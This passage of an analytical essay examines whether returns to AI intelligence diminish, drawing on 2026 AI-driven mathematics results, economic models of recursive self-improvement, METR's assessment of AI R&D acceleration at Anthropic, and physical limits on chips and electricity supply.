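The answer is no. An internal Claude model found an operator with no such subspace, and Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The release included a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Go Check Yourself ran this version through three separate checking programs, and all three accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

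The auditors also tested whether the Lean statement expressed the right problem, since a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. They confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. When they deleted the condition that the subspace be closed, the proof failed, as it should, because without that condition an invariant subspace always exists. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has written a step-by-step account of the construction for human readers.

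### What became scarce once proofs were cheap

Most of the results needed little compute. The model usage behind the ten August results would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the October results cost $100 to $1,000 each, and OpenAI said almost every one came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

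Those prices exclude failed attempts. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost between about $1,100 and $11,000, still at most a month or two of a mathematician's salary. The hardest problems may cost more. One of the October papers proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI said the proof had not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more compute.

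Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how formal checking, rare until the summer of 2026, quickly became easy. In May, Meta published Lean versions of 26 textbooks that were full of errors. In early September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing some 13 million lines of code that satisfied experts. By 9 November, the same job took 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that fills tens of thousands of pages and that no person had fully understood, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

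Amodei expects AI to loosen the other limits on progress in the long run, and in mathematics it loosened the limit of proof checking within months. This was easy because checking a proof is itself only reasoning. A person or an AI still has to state the question correctly, and that work is less advanced. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set their AI agents on open problems, lists 57,410 of them but has formal statements for only 1,939, or about 3 percent.

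Human understanding has lagged behind. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of the proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an algorithm can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career, yet she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, its central construction was unlike anything she knew, and its basic claims were scattered across the text, so she had to ask Astra to piece them together.

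Few people can review specialized mathematics. The journalist Wendy Grossman (2026) writes in *Mathslopapocalypse* that a specialist once told her perhaps 20 or 30 people in the world could understand the specialist's work. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao warned that proofs could go from scarce to overabundant, with results arriving faster than people can review them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

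Experts can work quickly when a result matters enough to them. In late October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for a basic logic problem must be. Within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The 372 October problems probably won't all attract volunteers of that calibre.

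Whether human understanding is a bottleneck depends on what mathematics is meant to produce. If the goal is theorems, AI can continue without human readers. OpenAI's October proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, so these answers are not "ephemeral", unlike those in Agrawal's model. But in *A beginning for mathematics*, Daniel Litt (2026) wants the profession's institutions to deepen human understanding, and by that measure the limited time of a few experts holds back progress.

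Aaronson knew of no direct application for any of the October results. One speeds up the Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, but only very slightly, and he does not expect anyone to use the new method in practice soon. This looks like the diminishing value that Amodei described to Patel. Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to prove useful once mathematicians understand them, unless people leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

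Mathematicians show no sign yet of running out of questions. A well-stated question has become very easy to hand to an AI model. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Dave Anderson, 2026) describes the method as giving a model a link to the problem, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two. Good new questions may become the scarce input, as some mathematicians expect, but nobody seems to have measured this.

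### Do returns fall as problems get harder?

The totals for 2026 reflect a large rise in ability, so they don't measure the marginal return to a small one. The available figures are mixed. OpenAI's model solved or partly solved about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems in October, compared with 45 percent in an earlier announcement, but the two figures may come from problems of very different difficulty. Famous problems were solved too, including 32 percent of djbinder's most-discussed problems. However, companies have good reason to aim their best models at famous problems, some of which are not especially hard.

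Progress on the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against quickly falling returns. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver of the region in which a violation could have occurred. The October paper excluded a quarter of it, and the full proof followed less than seven weeks later. But P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, is still open, which suggests the opposite. Theorists had long regarded VP ≠ VNP as an easier first step toward solving it.

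Counting solved problems can also hide how much remains unknown. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP settle the conjecture by showing that the work needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial (any fixed power of the input's size). The best known method takes exponentially many steps, far more than the proofs show to be necessary, so the number actually needed could lie anywhere in between.

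Better data would start from a fixed list of problems whose difficulty was rated before any AI attempted them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems has suitable ratings. Contributors estimate how many mathematicians have seriously tried each problem (in ranges from 2–4 to 50–100) and how long the best-suited mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it. Researchers could run successive models on the whole list with the same compute and publish every failure. If each new model solved many more of the one-month problems but hardly any of the ten-year ones, returns to intelligence would be lower on harder problems. Running one model with ten times the compute would separately show the benefit of longer thinking.

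The list of problems has to stay fixed because the easy ones get solved first. If solved problems were removed, the success rate could fall even while the models improved. Bloom's finding about human researchers has the same ambiguity. OpenAI's release is of limited use here because it included the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

### Answers that a computer can check

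Mathematics needs no laboratory, and its famous problems also come with an exact statement of what would count as a solution. A computer can check whether a proposed proof is right, so a model can try many arguments and keep the one that passes. OpenAI's model failed on roughly ten of every eleven problems, but the failed attempts used only compute. A drug company with one good candidate in eleven has to test them on cells, animals and people to find out which one it is.

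Checkable answers also make it easy to train models on mathematics. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of problems and reinforce whatever led to correct solutions, without paying anyone to grade the answers. Epoch AI selected its open problems so that a program can check any proposed solution, and it sells access to those programs. Nobody can write such a program for a theory of ageing or a plan to reform a ministry. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

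The results of 2026 therefore mix two effects. Returns to intelligence may be unusually high in mathematics, and AI may have gained more ability in mathematics than in other subjects because training works so well there. If the second effect is large, biology could advance more slowly than mathematics even if experiments took no time. An observer might then conclude that returns to intelligence are low in biology, when the actual cause was that AI had gained less of the intelligence biology needs.

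## AI research: can more intelligence make up for limited compute?

Much of AI research is as easy to check as mathematics, since researchers can measure whether a program runs faster. But testing a new training method requires training a model, which takes chips. AI research is also the only field whose product is more intelligence. In the tenth footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says he thinks powerful AI will probably help create still more powerful AI, but that the effect will be "smaller than you might imagine" because of decreasing marginal returns to intelligence. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but thinks factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect.

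Amodei presents two separate claims as one. The first is that AI's help will not speed up AI research very much. The second is that even if AI itself improves very fast, laboratories, hospitals and ministries will limit the progress it brings elsewhere. If models improved ten times as fast as before but new drugs took as long as ever to reach patients, the first claim would be wrong and the second would be right.

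Decreasing returns alone do not establish the claim about AI research. Suppose 1 percent more intelligence raises research output by only 0.5 percent. If that extra research makes the next model 1.5 percent more intelligent, each round of improvement is still bigger than the last. For the footnote to hold, the gains have to shrink over the whole loop, from better models to better research and back to better models. Limited compute is the most likely reason they would. If researchers need experiments to tell good ideas from bad ones, and thinking cannot replace those experiments, a company with a fixed number of chips will soon have more ideas than it can test. The limit would also have to take hold early, because the effect would not stay small if research first became a thousand times more productive.

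### The loop from algorithms to research and back

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that data could test. Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and most of his co-authors are academic economists. They ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI's own contribution keeps speeding it up without growth in people or compute. This requires less than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time. Even AI that could do all the research by itself would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because ideas might get harder to find faster than the AI got better at finding them.

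Their model begins with algorithmic efficiency, A, which measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. The compute needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 from its release in 2019 to 2026. Better algorithms and more training compute both raise the resulting model's capabilities, C. More capable models then help researchers improve the algorithms further.

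An elasticity describes the strength of each step, as the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. To get the strength of the loop, one multiplies the elasticities along it. If algorithms that are 1 percent better raise capabilities by 2 percent, and each 1 percent of capability brings 0.3 percent more improvement per year, the loop has a strength of 0.6. Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, either by making it easier or by using up the easy discoveries. Acceleration sustains itself when

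ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1

Here Ȧ is the improvement in algorithms per year, and ε(Ȧ, A) is its elasticity with respect to A. The threshold is one because if algorithms become twice as good and the yearly improvement also doubles, the growth rate stays the same. Growth accelerates if the yearly improvement more than doubles and slows if it less than doubles. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below one, so growth in AI can accelerate only if the loop through capabilities raises the total above one.

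### A threshold of 15 percent

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort, and rewrite it as a product of three terms:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to algorithms) > 1

They estimate the return to research by comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale based on many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, so the last term is 4.5/ln 2, or about 6.5. Nobody has measured the middle term properly, so they calculate how large it would have to be, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more ECI point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7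 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

A rough estimate of the actual figure comes from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so progress would slow if the number of people and the amount of compute stopped growing. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to meet the threshold.

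The 9 percent is probably too high as an average, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their own work is only one input to research. It may still be too low for the present, because an average over 16 points doesn't show any rise along the way, and a single doubling of research output within 4.5 points would meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models.

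The threshold is no more certain, because the paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms have been improving, and each implies a different threshold if research effort still triples every year. Some of the estimates cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
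|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining of the largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, the baseline) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 7% |

In the last row, the estimated 9 percent is already above the threshold. But research effort may have been growing faster than threefold since companies began to use so much AI labour, which would push the threshold back up. The calculation shows which quantities matter, but it gives little reason to be confident about which side of the threshold AI progress is on.

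Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a similarly uncertain conclusion through a different argument. He objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, whereas if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks.

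Self-sustaining acceleration requires the returns on capability and efficiency to both be greater than one. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the plausible ranges for both extend well below one. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of his simulations. His model leaves out the compute used for experiments, and including it would probably lower that figure.

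### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

The loop requires only that AI get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, as opposed to the broad capabilities that raise output in the rest of the economy. Narrow acceleration would probably also speed up other work with easily checked answers, such as programming and much of mathematics, while progress on messier work stayed slow. It could later spread to messier work, for example if a system built to score well on benchmarks discovered how to learn from far fewer examples. But even a very strong loop inside AI research might not bring rapid change outside it, so Amodei's two claims have to be tested separately.

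Progress can also accelerate for a while and then stall. By Amdahl's law, if training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making existing models run faster, and least with designing new kinds of models.

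They also report a METR experiment from July 2026 in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed and kept producing gains for longer. This is direct evidence of decreasing returns to more work by the same model, though it comes from a single run by the agents. A smarter model might find improvements that the weaker one would miss however long it searched. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the branches within their reach, after which only a taller picker can get more apples.

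### Two opposite estimates for compute and researchers

Whether thinking can replace experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first attempt to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They reasoned that a company keeping its costs down will use more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, and that they could infer σ from the size of the shift. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, training compute and the rental price of chips.

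In their baseline version, σ is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. In an alternative version, they count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, reasoning that a company training larger models also needs larger experiments. The estimate then falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements, like planes and pilots.

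The same purchases can support either the view that compute and researchers' thinking are substitutes or the view that they are complements, as an invented example shows. Suppose a unit of compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it. A company buys a hundred times as much research compute, for ten times the money. If we count raw compute, the price fell and the company bought far more per researcher, as it would if the two were substitutes. If we count experiments at the scale of the largest models, each now costs ten times as much, and the company can run only as many as before. It spent ten times as much on these experiments instead of relying more on its researchers' thinking, as it would if the two were complements.

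If σ is above one, a company with a fixed stock of chips can make explosive progress as its AI gets better at research, provided that new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below one, compute caps the research effort however much intelligence the company adds. Progress could then explode only if algorithmic discoveries sped one another up so strongly that a fixed team of humans would be enough to set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

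Which version is closer to the truth depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If tests at one-thousandth of full scale are reliable, the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu treat this multiplier as fixed. An AI that was better at designing small experiments could raise it, and intelligence would then make up for limited compute even in the version with near-frontier experiments. Some evidence suggests this would be difficult. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others showing that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. They add that developers may have found such improvements because they were building ever larger models, and that a company short of compute would look for different ones.

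Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same year, in which OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not change either value of σ, but both could be distorted if the true ratio changed over the years. The near-zero estimate would be affected most, because assuming a fixed ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

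Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks give qualitatively similar results, but in one check, a different way of calculating the price of compute lowers the baseline estimate to 0.89, which implies that labour and compute are complements. All the data come from human researchers, and a much cleverer AI might trade off thinking and testing differently. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. That would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the chips.

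### From faster coding to faster research

The published measurements of AI's effect on AI research describe different stages of the work. The largest number is about code. In *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. (To merge code is to add it to the company's shared software.)

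Research output grows less than eightfold when researchers produce eight times as much code, because they also think, read, plan experiments and talk to one another. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the increase in research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb–Douglas function gives the square root of eight, or 2.83 times the output.

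The result barely depends on how easily code can replace the rest of the job. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is 0.5, researchers shift their time away from coding, so they could produce eight times the code only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The time this frees for other work still raises their total output to 2.75 times its original level. If σ is 2, they spend most of their time coding, so each hour has to be only 4.8 times as productive to produce eight times the code, and total output rises to 2.91 times its original level.

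Kwa lowers his central estimate to about 2.5 because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. The estimate's main weakness is that AI may write more lines to do the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many, which Kwa calls a sketchy estimate, output rises by a factor of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also be producing software they would not have bothered to write by hand, or coding more because it has become fun. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

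Workers' own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity vary widely. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, engineers and managers, between February and April 2026. The survey distinguished the speed of work from its value, because AI can help someone quickly finish many tasks that were hardly worth doing. Reported productivity gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's own staff reported about four times.

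There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In an earlier METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. They used early-2025 models and had little experience with them, but the trial shows how wrong people can be about their own speed. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

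A company with more productive researchers still has the same number of chips. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which overall research speed equals labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If compute is fixed, multiplying researcher output by 2.83 multiplies research speed by only 1.77, and doubling research speed would require about 3.5 times the researcher output. This helps explain how Anthropic could report a large rise in productivity and also write, in April 2026, that AI was still "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

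Greenblatt's formula assumes that σ between labour and compute is exactly one, but Whitfill and Wu could not determine its value. The table uses his weights, holds compute fixed and varies σ.

| σ between research labour and compute | Research output if labour is 2.5 times as productive | Research output if labour is 100 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 12.6 |
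| 2.6 | 1.8 | 41 |

At today's level of productivity, the value of σ makes little difference unless it is very close to zero, but after a hundredfold gain it makes an enormous difference. A company could therefore see AI speed up its research year after year without knowing whether limited compute was about to end the speedup.

### From faster research to faster progress

The best evidence on progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models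 About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

Most of the published case rests on Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from a single jump with Mythos.

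METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Capabilities rise with both training compute and better algorithms, and training compute was already growing four- to fivefold a year, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. If it kept growing at that rate, better algorithms had to supply all of the acceleration. On their baseline figures, algorithmic progress would have to become about 3.4 times as fast for overall progress to double, which is much more than the 1.77-fold speedup Kwa derived from Anthropic's code. Either AI has sped up research by far more than the code figures imply, or the benchmark scores overstate the acceleration.

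Outsiders cannot settle whether compute limits the returns to intelligence because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. It found no obvious bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. That analysis was the most valuable part for this question. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

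Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction as METR's. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its Risk Report, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

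That threshold is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

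### How footnote 10 has held up

Amodei's claim that AI's help would have only a modest effect on AI progress looks wrong so far. If METR is roughly right, two years after he wrote the footnote, AI accounts for most of a doubling in the pace of AI progress at one of the leading companies. Even recently, some specialists expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Amodei's view had also changed by the time of his January 2026 essay.

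Marginal returns to intelligence in AI research may well be decreasing, as the NanoGPT agents' results suggest, but they have not decreased fast enough to keep the effect small. A doubling also doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because Anthropic's compute was growing at the same time. Compute could still become the bottleneck as AI takes over more of the thinking. In that case, the footnote would be right about the later course of AI progress, though it was wrong about the start.

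METR's results do not weaken his other claim, that factors outside AI will limit what smarter AI can achieve. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and models could keep improving at those for years without making a cell culture grow any faster.

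## Computer chips and power: physical law and the time it takes to build

Whether or not thinking can replace some of the compute in AI research, the leading companies keep buying more compute, so they depend on chip factories and power stations. Chips and power are a good test of the last of Amodei's five factors, physical laws. The limits he names for computers are the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, the number of transistors a chip can hold per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable, and the speed of light. Amodei is right to call physical laws "absolute", but they constrain an industry only when it gets close to the limits they set.

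### Transistor density and the speed of light

A transistor is a tiny switch that lets current through or blocks it. Nvidia's H100, one of the leading AI chips of 2023, has 80 billion of them on 814 square millimetres of silicon, which puts them about 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) apart. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the smallest workable transistor at 2.5 to 15 nanometres wide. If a transistor is too small, electrons leak through it when it should be off. At a spacing of 15 nanometres, the same area would hold about 44 times as many transistors. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected much slower progress, with the distance between neighbouring gates (the parts that open and close the switches) shrinking only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

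A company that cannot fit more transistors on a chip can buy more chips, so a limit on density does not cap total computing. But the speed of light makes it harder to use those chips together. The H100's clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and light travels 16 centimetres in one tick, so chips further apart than that cannot exchange a result within a tick. Designers therefore pack the parts closely. This concentrates the heat, so the energy each operation uses limits how tightly they can pack them.

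### How far chips are from the energy minimum

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of the memory into one, which lowers the memory's entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which they do by absorbing heat. At 300 kelvin (27°C), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

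An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws 700 watts, so each operation takes 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules. To compare this with Landauer's bound, we need to know how many bits each operation erases. A multiplication turns two 16-bit numbers into one, so even an ideal circuit erases about 16 bits. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) suggests N log N as a more realistic figure for N-bit numbers, or 64 bits here. Real circuits erase more. If we scale up the 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe, a 16-bit one has about 4,800 transistors. It switches a tenth of them per operation, so it might erase 480 bits.

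| Bits erased per 16-bit operation | Minimum energy at 300 K (joules) | Energy an H100 uses, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (ideal circuit) | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 15 million |
| 64 (N log N) | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 million |
| 480 (practical multiplier) | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 500,000 |

Nvidia has released more efficient chips since, but a chip ten times as efficient would still use more than a million times the minimum in the first row. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a similar estimate for 8-bit operations. It assumes that each operation erases 10 bits and that chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so efficiency could improve by a factor of up to about three million.

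Changing the temperature makes little difference. The minimum is 24 percent higher for a chip running at 100°C. Cooling the chip to near absolute zero greatly lowers the minimum, but the refrigerator then uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

The assumption that the computer erases information matters much more, because Landauer's bound applies only to erasure. A reversible computer would keep its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to restore its memory. Readers discussing Amodei's essay online worked out that such a computer would need enough memory for all the intermediate results, take about twice as long, and still use energy to erase the final answers. Faster computation also uses more energy. According to *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), a computer could reach Landauer's minimum only by staying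 in equilibrium throughout, so any calculation that finishes in a finite time uses more.

Ho and colleagues estimate that an ordinary transistor needs roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum energy for each switch, partly because random heat would otherwise corrupt the bit it holds. Each switch also charges a wire, and in the middle of their ranges the wires use about four times as much energy as the transistors. Their central estimate is that conventional chips can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of roughly five. A chip at that limit would still use about 75,000 times the minimum energy for an ideal circuit.

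The 200-fold limit applies to only one technology. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible computing, links that use light instead of wires, and chips that compute in memory. An AI that made one of these practical would raise the limit.

The efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take 21 years and a 15-million-fold gain would take 64. If AI made progress ten times as fast, conventional chips would reach their limit in about two years, well within Amodei's window of five to ten years. High returns to intelligence in chip design would therefore make this limit matter sooner.

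### The queue for electricity

In 2026, many data-centre builders are waiting for gas turbines, which burn natural gas to drive a generator. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). (One gigawatt would run about 83,000 servers with eight H100s each, at 12 kilowatts per server.) In August, Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 gigawatts and lead times of three years or more, according to *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026). Mitsubishi had a backlog of 35 gigawatts of large turbines, according to *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (Penrod, 2026). By September, newly ordered turbines were due for delivery in 2032, according to *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers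 and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026).

Buyers spend most of that time waiting in a queue. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the world's turbine manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 gigawatts a year and described six-year lead times, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). The three backlogs add up to about 221 gigawatts, which is more than three years of production at that capacity.

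Data-centre owners can afford to pay a lot to skip the queue. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an H100 cost $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so even a tenfold rise in electricity prices would have less than doubled the total cost. But until manufacturers build more turbines, a buyer who pays to get one earlier only delays another buyer.

Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity, and Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026). A new factory takes many years to earn back its cost, so its owner needs to expect lasting demand. Siemens Energy now thinks demand could stay high through 2035, as reported in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026). The company also plans to make 50 percent more transformers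 by 2030, or about 11 percent more each year. Data centres need transformers whether they take power from the grid or generate their own.

Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, far faster than any of this. AI's electricity use has been able to grow faster than the power supply because it started so small. In 2025 Forethought estimated that AI chips used only 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that their share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. But if AI's electricity use grew as fast as training compute has, with chips improving at their usual rate, that hundredfold increase would take less than four years. After that, AI could grow only as fast as improvements in power supply and chip efficiency allowed.

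Chip production also has queues. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, supplies the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on leading chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* puts the usual time to build a factory of any kind at one to two years, and the wait for some specialized equipment at more than a year. A chip plant needs both the building and the machines before it can produce anything.

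### Which delays intelligence could shorten

Engineers have already found ways around the turbine queue. Robb describes data-centre developers buying industrial boilers and steam turbines, and EconoTimes reports that others are looking for used gas turbines. Powerful AI could search for such alternatives more thoroughly, though popular ones soon have queues too. AI could also reduce the need for power. In a data centre with a fixed electricity supply, twice as efficient chips do twice as much computing, and better software achieves the same without new equipment.

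Better management could speed up the factories themselves. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, before robots replace anyone. They multiply a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run organizations, and a twofold gain from people moving into manual work. The last factor is extra labour, so at most a sixfold gain comes from intelligence. They are unsure of these numbers, and even sixfold looks high for a plant whose furnaces already run all night, since it would need more furnaces to increase output that much.

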